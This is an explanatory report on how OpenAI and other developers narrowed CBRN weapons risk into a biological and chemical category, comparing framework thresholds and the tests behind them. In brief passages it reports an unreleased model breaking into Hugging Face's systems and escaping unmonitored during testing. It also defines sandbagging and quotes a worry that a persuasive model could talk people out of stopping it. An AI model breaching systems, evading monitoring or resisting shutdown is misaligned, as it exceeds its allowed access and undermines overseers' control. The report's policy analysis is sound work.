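# How AI developers regrouped CBRN risk into a biological and chemical category

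## What CBRN means and how AI developers came to use it

Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked the help its models could give with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a single risk. On 15 April, it narrowed this category to "Biological and Chemical" capability in the second version of its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. It moved nuclear and radiological capability to a lower tier, for subjects that it researches but does not commit to measuring at each major release.

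CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Soldiers and emergency planners used the term for years before anyone applied it to AI. In 2023, the US government and OpenAI both adopted it with all four types included. Some developers have since put chemical and biological risks in a category of their own. Meta did so two months before OpenAI, and Anthropic followed in February 2026. Google DeepMind and European and American lawmakers kept all four types together.

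### The four weapon types

A chemical weapon is a toxic compound that injures, incapacitates or kills by acting on living tissue. In *Farewell to WMD* (2011), a critique of the term "weapons of mass destruction", the security scholar Christian Enemark writes that the compound has to be toxic enough to cause casualties and stable enough to survive dispersal, after which heat, wind or rain can weaken it. An attacker also needs a great deal of it to approach the lethality of the other types, so quantity and delivery are the main obstacles. Besides military nerve agents, the National Academies' fact sheet for journalists, *Chemical Attack* (2004), includes industrial chemicals and toxins. Toxins are poisons made by living things, and they fall under the treaties on both chemical and biological weapons.

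A biological weapon is a disease-causing microorganism, such as a bacterium or virus, that someone releases on purpose. The harm depends heavily on the organism. Anthrax does not pass from person to person, and antibiotics can treat it. Smallpox is contagious and doctors usually cannot treat it after infection, but the virus has been very hard to obtain since its eradication from nature in the late 1970s. Enemark adds that microorganisms may not survive release or bad weather, that symptoms appear only after an incubation period, and that the disease may spread to the attacker's own side. Attackers also need skill, and OpenAI's concern is that AI could give more people access to expert knowledge and help with laboratory work.

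A nuclear weapon destroys a wide area within moments through blast, heat and radiation, and no medical response can undo the immediate damage. Basic information about weapon design is public, as OpenAI acknowledges, but building a working weapon takes extensive, classified expertise. Even if that expertise leaked, a builder would still need specialised equipment and fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction.

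A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The best-known kind is the "dirty bomb", which scatters the material with conventional explosives. The National Academies' *Nuclear Attack* (2005) opens by distinguishing dirty bombs from nuclear weapons, because the public easily confuses the two. The harm comes from exposure to radiation and from contaminated ground. The main obstacle to making a radiological weapon is getting enough radioactive material, which the US Congressional Research Service's *Dirty Bombs* calls "the necessary ingredient".

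These differences matter for AI because a language model mostly supplies information. It can explain a procedure or help a user work out why a step failed, but it cannot provide plutonium or a radioactive source. A capable model could therefore remove much of an attacker's difficulty when know-how is scarce, but less when material is scarce. On this reasoning, the added risk from AI looks greatest for biological weapons and perhaps least for radiological ones. Nuclear weapons require both scarce knowledge and scarce material, so a model could help with only part of the problem. Chemical weapons are harder to place because their materials are easier to obtain than fissile material, but advice alone does not solve the problems of quantity and delivery.

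### Where the grouping comes from

Enemark recounts that in 1948 the United Nations Commission for Conventional Armaments defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. This definition is one early text that groups all four types together. The commission dealt with conventional arms and wanted to establish what lay outside its remit, so it didn't need to decide which of the excluded weapons was easiest to build.

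Armed forces grouped these weapons together to organise protection against them, using the abbreviations ABC (atomic, biological, chemical) and NBC (nuclear, biological, chemical). The trade journal Domestic Preparedness lists both among various attempts to cover the weapons with one term. CBRN began to replace NBC in the 1990s, and the added R, for radiological, reflected growing concern about dirty bombs. NBC sometimes covered radiological weapons too. NATO's 2003 doctrine *AJP-3.8*, for example, defined NBC defence as protection against all four types of weapon and against hazardous releases not caused by an attack.

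In this setting, the four are grouped together because each can cause contamination, leaving something harmful in the air, on the skin or on the ground. Much of the same equipment helps against all four, such as sealed suits, air filters and shelters with the air pressure kept above that outside. NATO now defines CBRN materials by the hazard they may pose to its populations, territory and forces. It reserves "weapon of mass destruction" for a weapon that uses such materials and can cause widespread devastation and loss of life. A small release of an industrial chemical can therefore be a CBRN matter without involving a weapon of mass destruction.

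Civil defence planners had similar reasons for grouping the four types of weapon together. The US Department of Homeland Security and the National Academies began producing fact sheets in 2003, one for each type of attack, to prepare journalists for the threats facing the country, according to the department's page for its *Chemical Attack Fact Sheet*. A fire brigade can plan for contaminated casualties without knowing how hard each weapon was to make. The grouping is imperfect even for protection, since a suit that keeps out fallout does nothing against a nuclear blast.

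Enemark objected to extending a shared label from protection to threat assessment. The weapon types differ in how people make and deploy them, how predictable and lethal they are, and how people can respond to them. He thought the common label hid the paramount danger of nuclear weapons and exaggerated the danger of chemical weapons, whose destructive power he compared to that of conventional arms. He was writing about arms control long before the present AI policies, and more about "weapons of mass destruction" than about CBRN, but his objection also applies to any policy that has to judge how likely an attack is. It does not particularly support a combined biological and chemical category, because Enemark wanted to treat each type separately.

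### How the grouping entered AI policy

The US government brought CBRN into its central policy on AI with *Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order created a legal class of "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform, or could easily be made to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks: "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control.

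The definition treated the four types alike, but the duties that went with it were mostly about biology. A section on AI and CBRN threats had "a particular focus on biological weapons". It required the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess, within 180 days, how people might misuse AI to develop any of the four. The rest of the section covered a National Academies study of biosecurity and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, with no separate measure for chemical weapons.

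The reporting rules also singled out biological risk. Companies had to tell the government the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Until official guidance on such tests existed, the rule required results for only one of the four CBRN types, biological weapons. The interim computing threshold for reporting a model was 10²⁶ operations in general, but only 10²³, a thousandth of that, for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, had to build tools to evaluate nuclear, biological and chemical threats, among others. The four-part name therefore already covered risks that received quite uneven attention. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*,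 but by then companies had built the category into their own policies.

Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, several weeks before the order. The version that took effect in October 2024 sets a single threshold for all CBRN weapons. OpenAI (2023) released the beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework's four tracked risks were CBRN, cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI presented the framework as one way of meeting the voluntary safety commitments it had made that July, and credited other organisations that had published scaling policies.

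OpenAI wrote that its decisions to group certain risks were "motivated by operational efficiencies" and by the wish for a fairly compact list. That is a reasonable way to begin when there is little evidence, and OpenAI called its thresholds speculative at the time, but the grouping does not show that the four risks rise together as models improve. The same document already singled out biological and chemical threats as having less demanding material requirements. For chemical threats, there was also a recent example involving AI, a 2022 experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery model to design toxic molecules.

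### What a safety framework does

Both companies' documents are safety frameworks, published policies that state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when a model has them. The frameworks center on capability thresholds, predefined levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. For example, Anthropic's CBRN threshold of October 2024 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. A model at that level needed stronger protection against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy.

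In OpenAI's 2025 version, the process starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause severe harm and how. The company uses this to set thresholds and design tests. Before a release, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker might find a way past refusals. They send the results to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has reached a threshold. The committee may ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or an outside assessment. If the model has reached a threshold, the committee considers whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

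In these tests, developers try to estimate uplift, the help a model gives someone beyond what they could achieve with other available tools. A correct answer to a dangerous question gives little uplift if the same answer is in a textbook. Uplift also depends on who is asking. Developers pay special attention to novices, people with a basic relevant technical background but no specialist weapons expertise. Developers focus on them because novices far outnumber experts, and help that makes little difference to an expert could enable a novice to make a weapon.

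Measured uplift also depends on what a model is compared with. OpenAI measures a novice's gain against unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic's 2024 test of its safeguards is whether attackers could get help that greatly increases their ability to do catastrophic harm "relative to other available tools", with no date fixed. Under that wording, a new model's measured uplift can shrink just because rival models have spread. OpenAI's fixed date prevents this, but the company allows itself to adjust its safeguards, under certain conditions, if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections.

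A category's boundaries determine which of these steps apply to a given danger. OpenAI measures its upper tier, the Tracked Categories, at every release that the framework covers, and each category has thresholds tied to safeguards. It also promises to publish its capability evaluations "for each Tracked Category" with each major release. These usually appear in the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. For the lower tier, the Research Categories, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests, and to share summaries of its findings "where feasible", so outsiders may find no published results on what a new model can do in those areas.

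The boundary has less effect on when safeguards begin. A joint CBRN threshold is naturally read as one that a model reaches by giving serious help with any of the four types of weapon, so the type with the lowest barriers would trigger the safeguards first. If biology is that type, removing nuclear weapons from the category would not delay the safeguards. But it would remove the standing obligation to check each new model for nuclear risk and publish the result.

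## OpenAI's framework from 2023 to 2025: from four weapon types to two

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the lower tier in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, and it announced and explained that change. It also rewrote the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, but its change log omits most of those edits. Several of them affect chemistry, which is still in the category's name but now has a smaller part in the thresholds and tests.

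### One scale for four weapons

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rates each tracked risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical, and all four CBRN weapon types share one scale. A model rates Low if it is about as useful to an attacker as a textbook or a search engine. It rates Medium if it helps existing experts make a known threat, for instance with supplier details or with tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is rarely written down. OpenAI thought the danger at this level was limited because such people already have the expertise and have reputations in their field.

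A model is rated High if it enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or if it enables anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to make a CBRN threat. It is rated Critical if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat, if anyone at all could use it to make a known threat, or if it could carry out the whole process itself once someone connects it to the right equipment.

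OpenAI planned to grade each model twice, before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if the second grade was Medium or lower, and develop it further only if that grade was High or lower. Because a single CBRN grade covered all four weapon types, a grade above Medium due to any one of them could block a release.

The beta gives three arguments for dividing risks into categories. Testers can get more out of a model by adapting it to one field, specialists can design better tests for their own field, and safeguards can be narrower and less disruptive. OpenAI also observed that improvements in different domains "do not necessarily occur at the same rate", so a rise in any one category was enough to trigger its commitments. These points would also support splitting CBRN, since a virologist has no special insight into uranium enrichment and a model might improve at one subject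 long before the other. OpenAI's only stated reason for grouping risks was "operational efficiencies", which is a matter of convenience.

Only one remark in the 2023 scale distinguishes between the four weapon types. Beside the High threshold, OpenAI explains that enabling people with basic training to make CBRN threats calls for drastic action, especially in biology and chemistry, because "their material requirements are not as onerous". OpenAI gives no clearer reason in either version for grouping chemistry with biology. It did not repeat the remark in 2025, although it mentioned the difficulty of getting fissile material when explaining the nuclear change.

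The beta also has a mock scorecard, with the letter X in place of percentages. In its main CBRN example, biologists with doctorates try to write instructions for developing a biological agent, some using only a search engine and others also using a GPT model. Testers compare the two groups on accuracy, completeness and innovation. A second example uses undergraduates instead. After each, OpenAI adds a sentence extending the result to people trained in chemistry and in the nuclear and radiological fields. The remaining example, on finding suppliers of DNA, is purely biological. Since the scorecard is only a template, it is weak evidence of what OpenAI later tested. Still, in 2023 the company at least imagined running the same comparison with specialists in all four fields.

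### Tracked Categories, Research Categories and the five criteria

In version 2, OpenAI replaced the old list of risks with two tiers. The Tracked Categories are Biological and Chemical, Cybersecurity, and AI Self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself. The lower tier, the Research Categories, includes some dangers that OpenAI cannot yet measure rigorously and others that would do little direct harm but could weaken its defences, such as sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use. Nuclear and Radiological is in the lower tier, mainly because much of the relevant information is classified and the physical barriers are high. OpenAI removed Persuasion, one of the four risks it tracked in 2023, from the framework entirely.

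Both tiers cover capabilities that might lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The beta had a similar financial figure but referred only to harm to "many individuals". The newer definition is easier to apply and sets a high threshold. OpenAI notes that its other safety work deals with many harms below this level, so the company may still address dangers that fall outside the framework.

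OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria, which were partly influenced by Meta's framework. The document gives only scattered examples of them, but most are easy to picture.

The risk has to be plausible, meaning that someone can trace a causal path from the model to severe harm. OpenAI gives the example of terrorists who consult a model to debug the development of a biological weapon. General unease about models' extensive scientific knowledge would not be enough without an account of who would use that knowledge and how.

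The risk has to be measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or borrow tests whose results closely track the potential for harm. OpenAI gives the example of a set of expert-written biological tests that cover five stages, from the first idea to release, and include laboratory troubleshooting. Nuclear risk seems to have been hard to measure this way, since OpenAI says that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

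The risk has to be severe, meaning that at least one plausible scenario reaches the level of harm in the definition. OpenAI estimates that a new disease that spread easily and killed a large share of those infected could cause millions of deaths, which would far exceed that level. An attack that killed forty people would not reach it unless the attack also caused enormous economic damage.

The risk has to be net new, meaning that people could not cause the same outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021, at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same kind of attacker. For example, if a government laboratory could already produce a certain pathogen in 2021, a model that helped the laboratory do so again would not add a net new risk, but a model that enabled a student to do it would.

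The last criterion is that the harm is "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or no feasible measure can prevent it once the event has happened. The release of a contagious agent with no vaccine clearly fits, while a slow campaign to shift public opinion fits less clearly because others may have time to notice and respond.

OpenAI did not publish a criterion-by-criterion assessment of any category. It briefly names three of the criteria for AI Self-improvement and says only that persuasion risks do not fit. It has no similar passage for Biological and Chemical. Because a capability needs to create only *a* risk that meets all five criteria, the combined category could qualify based on biological weapons even if chemical weapons would not qualify alone. Determining whether chemical weapons would qualify alone requires evidence from outside the framework.

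OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied version 2, describes the upper tier slightly differently. It calls Tracked Categories established areas "where we have mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". The list therefore partly reflects where OpenAI already had good tests. OpenAI had been developing tests in biology for some time, but the framework contains no comparable description of a chemical test.

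### How the thresholds changed

Version 2 has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI dropped Low and Medium because they had not affected its decisions in practice. High now means that a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical means that it creates a qualitatively new route with no ready precedent.

OpenAI also stopped grading models a second time with their safeguards on. It now called that approach flawed and began to assess the safeguards separately.

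The table compares the two versions. "Class A" is OpenAI's term for the bioterrorism agents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ranks as top priority.

| Clause | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High: novices | Someone with basic training in a relevant field can make a CBRN threat | Someone with a basic relevant technical background can make a known biological or chemical threat, with help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered |
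| High: experts | An expert can develop a new kind of threat | No such clause |
| Critical: experts | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, for example one comparable to a new Class A biological agent | Essentially unchanged |
| Critical: anyone | Anyone, trained or not, can make a known CBRN threat | No such clause |
| Critical: automation | With tools and equipment, the model completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new CBRN threat without human intervention | The same, but only for a regulated or new biological threat |
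| Response to High | Tighter security, and no release until safeguards bring the risk down to Medium | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard, and safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Response to Critical | No further development until safeguards bring the risk down to High | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security, plus contributions to public policy and pandemic preparedness |

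The name "Biological and Chemical" is most misleading for the category's automation clause. The clause covered any CBRN threat in the 2023 beta, but OpenAI replaced "CBRN" with "biological" in version 2 in 2025. Under the beta, a model that could run an automated laboratory and produce a chemical weapon from start to finish without human guidance would have been Critical, and OpenAI would have had to stop developing it until safeguards reduced the risk. Under version 2, the clause does not apply to that model. The model would probably still count as High, because a novice could use it to make a known chemical threat, but High allows development to continue with security controls in place.

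The expert clause at Critical is broader because it refers to a "highly dangerous novel threat vector" without naming a field. Read literally, it could cover a new chemical weapon. But the only comparison is with a biological agent, and the next column of OpenAI's table describes the danger in terms of high mortality and ease of transmission. Chemicals can contaminate people and places, but they do not reproduce and spread from one victim to the next as an infection does. It is unclear how dangerous a new compound would have to be for OpenAI to treat it as comparable. The public response OpenAI promises at this level, help with pandemic preparedness, also addresses disease.

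Version 2 also dropped the beta's rule that a model reached High if it enabled an expert to develop a new threat of any strength. This deletion is less conspicuous but may matter just as much. OpenAI had argued that even a weak new threat is a leading indicator of catastrophic ones, against which defences such as vaccines would be poor or missing. Under Version 2, a model that helped an expert design a new but only moderately dangerous toxic compound would reach neither High nor Critical, unless it could also help novices make known weapons. The 2022 experiment with a drug-discovery model had already raised this concern about new toxic molecules. The deletion affects biology too, but the Critical threshold at least includes a concrete comparison for biological threats.

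OpenAI covers chemical weapons most clearly in the High threshold for novices, where it names chemical threats directly. It describes the associated risk as more likely and more frequent biological or chemical terrorism by non-state groups using known types of weapon. Overall, OpenAI treats chemical weapons in the thresholds as an existing danger that AI could spread to more people, and includes very little about AI making those weapons worse.

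Perhaps OpenAI concluded that even an automated chemical attack would resemble past ones too closely to count as Critical, which is supposed to mean a qualitatively new route to severe harm. But it did not make this argument in the framework. The framework's change log covers the new general definitions of High and Critical, the five criteria and the new list of categories, but omits the narrower automation clause and the two deleted clauses.

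### Footnote 5 and the place of chemistry

In footnote 5, attached to the category's name, OpenAI says it will build safeguards against both biological and chemical threats. It will prioritize biological capability tests and use them as the indicators of High and Critical capability for the whole category. OpenAI's stated reason is "the higher potential severity of biological threats relative to chemical ones".

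In practice, a model's biological results determine when chemical safeguards begin. If a model does well enough on the biological tests, OpenAI can declare it High for the category and must then protect against both biological and chemical misuse. The footnote does not rule out chemical tests, and the committee that reviews the results can consider other evidence. But OpenAI does not commit to running any chemical tests or say what chemical result would move a model over the threshold if its biological results were low.

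There is a sensible case for this arrangement. Good tests are expensive, and some need laboratory work or outside experts. OpenAI was releasing models more often in 2025 and wanted automated tests that could keep up. If it had to choose, spending most of the effort on the weapon that could kill the most people made sense. Tying biological and chemical safeguards together could also reduce chemical risk, because a model that became dangerous in biology first would get chemical safeguards before it needed them.

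Severity is a reason to care more about the result of a biological test, but it does not make the test a good measure of chemical ability. The result can serve as an indicator for chemistry only if the two abilities rise together or the biological one comes first. If a model became useful for making chemical weapons while its biological scores were still low, the safeguards would come too late. OpenAI offers no evidence in the framework about which order is more likely. In 2023 it had warned that abilities in different domains may improve at different rates, and its criterion of measurability requires tests that "closely track" the potential for harm.

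The biological tests in the framework show why the overlap can't be taken for granted. Some of what they measure, such as obtaining materials or troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, probably has a counterpart in chemistry, but other parts concern living organisms. A model might be good at explaining why a cell culture failed and much less useful with a chemical reaction, or the reverse.

OpenAI's definition of the category suggests another reason for the pairing. The beta defined its category by the weapons that someone might make. Version 2 starts with the science, describing a model's ability to speed up research in biology and chemistry and to make that research, and the skills it requires, accessible to more people. OpenAI stresses that the same abilities could lead to discoveries and cures. The two fields share laboratories, suppliers and a good deal of training, so a category based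 on research skills might naturally include both. However, OpenAI never makes that argument, and a shared scientific background would not show that tests in one field can substitute for tests in the other.

The section on changes to the categories has notes on model autonomy, nuclear and radiological weapons, and persuasion, but doesn't explain why chemical weapons stayed in the framework. OpenAI also doesn't describe a chemical attack that would cause severe harm or identify the known chemical threats that the High threshold covers. Some of these omissions may be deliberate, since a company has good reason not to publish a list of the weapons that worry it most. But OpenAI could have explained in general terms why chemical weapons met the criteria without revealing which ones those are.

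### Reactions in 2025

Two detailed commentaries on version 2 discussed the new category with little concern. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that he was fine with narrowing CBRN to biology and chemistry. He considered biological weapons "by far the biggest of the four threats" and thought prioritisation was important. His reasoning supports giving nuclear and radiological weapons lower priority, but it would equally support a category for biology alone.

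Mowshowitz also judged that OpenAI had strengthened the biological and chemical thresholds and that the definitions made more sense. The comparison above only partly supports this. The fixed 2021 baseline is stricter than the beta's comparison with "existing resources", but OpenAI also removed one route to High and one route to Critical, and narrowed another. In the same piece, Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the change log because it was incomplete, and the changes to these routes are among those it leaves out.

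He was less happy with the lower tier as a whole. He argued that a risk still exists even if quantifying it requires more research, and that OpenAI should at least define High and Critical for the Research Categories and make qualitative judgements until better tests exist. He also missed the Low and Medium levels, which had helped him think about how dangerous different models were. Losing those levels matters for chemistry because a model that had begun to help trained chemists would have moved from Low to Medium under the beta's scale, and version 2 has no level to record that change.

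Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that he had no opinion on the change from CBRN to biology and chemistry. He criticized the High threshold because OpenAI does not specify whether a model has to enable 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or all of them. Among a million people with a basic technical background, 0.01% is a hundred people, which might be enough to worry about, but a test with a few dozen participants would almost certainly miss an effect that rare.

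Stein-Perlman nevertheless thought that biological, chemical and cyber misuse were relatively low-stakes, at least for models that a company runs on its own servers and can withdraw. He expected small-scale misuse to happen first, and people to notice it before anything larger happened. This argument seems more persuasive for chemical weapons, where a bigger attack generally needs more material, than for a contagious disease, where a single release could cause large-scale harm. If so, this is another difference between the two halves of the category.

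The commentators disagreed more sharply about persuasion. Mowshowitz strongly objected to its removal, while Stein-Perlman thought the removal was right. Mowshowitz could find only one technical ground for removing it, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, and he pointed out that a sufficiently persuasive model might convince people not to stop it. Neither commentator asked why chemistry had stayed in the upper tier.

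### The rewrite announced in 2026

Version 2 was still in force in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The company wrote then that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Pressure to change the framework came from cybersecurity that summer.

In early August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. Separately, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. On 18 August, the company published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), in which it promised to "evolve" the framework. It wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current version and covers training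 as well as release.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates back to 2023. Some passages do date from then, including the Critical clause on experts and new threats, which OpenAI carried over from the beta almost word for word. The list of categories and the five criteria are more recent.

OpenAI's stated reasons for the rewrite were cyber capability, the monitoring of models during training, and alignment (making models behave as intended). It did not mention biology or chemistry. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. A new version written in response to these events could easily leave the biological and chemical category unchanged.

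In the beta, OpenAI assigned a dedicated Preparedness team to run the tests and propose changes to the framework. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded this team in July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level in any category. It judged Astra under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. In version 2, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update.

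The categories did not change that autumn. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October for a life sciences model, still has sections on Biological and Chemical, Cybersecurity, and AI Self-Improvement. On 18 November the company described its wider approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which follows a model from research through internal use to public release but does not set out a new list of tracked dangers. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for version 2 by early December 2026, so the April 2025 grouping still stands.

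## What OpenAI tested under the biological and chemical category

In footnote 5, OpenAI committed to judging the whole biological and chemical category by biological tests. It was already close to doing this in December 2024, four months before the new framework, when it listed ten chemical and biological tests for its o1 model and only one covered chemical weapons. By September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, the list had no chemical tests.

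### The last CBRN ratings

OpenAI first raised its CBRN rating from Low to Medium in September 2024, for o1-preview, an early version of o1. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critical blog post from that autumn, described the finding as showing that the model could help trained experts plan a CBRN attack, and pointed out that this left open whether it could help a novice.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) rates the model's CBRN risk as Medium because o1 can help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat, a narrower finding than the category's name suggests. The card covers chemical and biological threats in one section and radiological and nuclear threats in another, so OpenAI was already separating the two pairs before it rewrote the framework. It concentrated on chemical and biological weapons as "the area of catastrophic risk with the lowest barriers to entry". This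 is a more direct reason for the pairing than any in the framework, but OpenAI did not support it with a comparison of the barriers for each weapon.

The nine biological tests covered planning, laboratory troubleshooting, tacit knowledge and the use of biological software. In one, 46 biology experts compared answers from human specialists with those from a version of o1 without the final safety training. The experts preferred o1's answers for accuracy 75% of the time.

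The remaining test was the only one to include chemistry. Biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, a contractor that works on national security and the life sciences, wrote 34 scenarios to test whether the model could help design new chemical or biological weapons. They rated 22 scenarios Medium and 12 Low. The model summarised published work well, but the experts found no significant uplift in designing threats that were both new and feasible. OpenAI did not publish how many of the scenarios were chemical or whether those scored differently. It also ran two sets of chemistry questions as background, one from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, but did not publish the scores.

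OpenAI ran three radiological and nuclear tests. Nine specialists held 42 conversations with a version of o1 that had not been trained to refuse requests. They rated 32 conversations Low and 10 Medium, after further review lowered four initial High ratings. The model also answered 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and 87 harder ones on expert and tacit knowledge, scoring 70% on the harder set. OpenAI rated radiological and nuclear risk Low, noting that the safety-trained version had refused all the prompts behind the Medium and High ratings. It warned that it had used no classified information and could therefore test only some of the steps. The overall CBRN rating was still Medium because biological risk determined it.

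OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, lists the same ten chemical and biological tests but gives no result for the joint design exercise. Experts rated 54 of the 123 radiological and nuclear conversations Medium, a much larger share than for o1. The experts were different this time, so the rise may not be due to the model. OpenAI again concluded that the released version could not meaningfully help with radiological or nuclear weapons.

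OpenAI tested chemistry even less in February 2025. Deep research is an agent that searches the web and writes reports, and OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* lists six tests for it, all biological. Signature Science repeated its design exercise with 31 scenarios, this time on biological threats only. OpenAI published the model's score of 90% on WMDP's biology questions, but not its score on the benchmark's chemistry questions. Two of the three radiological and nuclear tests remained. OpenAI again rated the model Medium, the same rating it gave in its *GPT-4.5 system card*. But it now wrote that several biological tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, which would raise their rating to High.

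OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, released in April 2025, was the first under version 2 of the framework. The company reported four tests in the new category, all biological, and placed both models below the High threshold. It repeated the warning about novices and expected its models to cross the threshold soon.

### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combines deep research's ability to gather and analyse sources with a browser it can operate and a terminal where it can run code. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treats the launch as High in the biological and chemical category, while acknowledging that it has no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

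OpenAI argued that a series of small improvements could carry its models past the threshold without any single release looking decisive. Earlier models had already come close, and each new one was only slightly better than the last. OpenAI therefore chose to apply the safeguards early rather than wait for a release that showed a large jump.

OpenAI describes the threshold more narrowly in this passage than in the framework. Version 2 of the framework sets the High threshold at helping novices create known "biological or chemical threats", but here OpenAI describes its "defined threshold" as help with severe biological harm. The company then repeats footnote 5 and lists seven tests, all biological.

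Four of the seven tests were ones o3 took in April. On long written questions about planning, the agent scored above 20% in each of the five stages, as o3 did when it could browse the web. On 350 virology questions, it did no better than earlier models, though all the models beat the average human score of 40%. It had the best score of any model on 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but fell short of the median expert's 42%. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, it beat the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile, but not the 80% that experts scored as a group when their most common answer to each question was counted.

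The other three tests relied more on expert judgement:

- Signature Science again looked at the design of new threats. Its team included chemistry experts, but OpenAI described the exercise as one on biological weapons. The experts rated no conversation Critical and found no significant uplift in designing threats that were new, feasible and dangerous.
- SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. On tasks that needed little searching, the two performed about equally well.
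- Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts spent three to five hours each with a version trained not to refuse. They put its average success at about 7.7 out of 10, and thought that it could help graduate students considerably. It also made mistakes that could set a moderately experienced person back by months.

The scores alone do not explain why OpenAI treated the agent as High and o3 as below High. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an independent commentary from the time, also found that the two models performed similarly on the company's tests. The clearest gains were in finding and combining scattered information, which SecureBio thought would be particularly useful to a malicious user. SecureBio's view is a reasonable ground for caution, but it is a judgement about biology based on a few dozen questions and some expert impressions.

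In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI's decision to classify the agent as High without definitive evidence as a good example for other developers. This caution makes the rating harder to interpret, though, because High can now mean either that a model has the capability or that OpenAI cannot confidently rule it out.

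OpenAI also tested whether novices could get useful help from ChatGPT agent with its safeguards on. A vendor recruited contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes, one about anthrax and the other about a plant toxin. They used ChatGPT agent for one quiz and search engines but no language model for the other. The toxin quiz was the closest thing to a chemical test in the system card, because toxins count as both chemical and biological weapons.

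On the toxin quiz, people without the agent averaged 44.7% and people with it averaged 50.5%. On the anthrax quiz, the averages were 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, defined as a Cohen's d of 0.6, or a difference of 0.6 standard deviations between the two averages. Neither quiz showed an effect that large. But the groups had only 33 to 48 people each, and the published margins of error for the toxin quiz are compatible with anything from no gain to a gain of nearly 15 percentage points. The result makes very large uplift unlikely in this setting but doesn't exclude a smaller one. It is also weak evidence about the model's underlying ability, because the safeguards may have held back some answers, and it provides no evidence about nerve agents or industrial chemicals.

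### Safeguards built around biology

The High rating changed what OpenAI had to do before release. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* called the safeguards "load-bearing" for the first time, because the company's case for safety now depended on them as well as on the model's limits.

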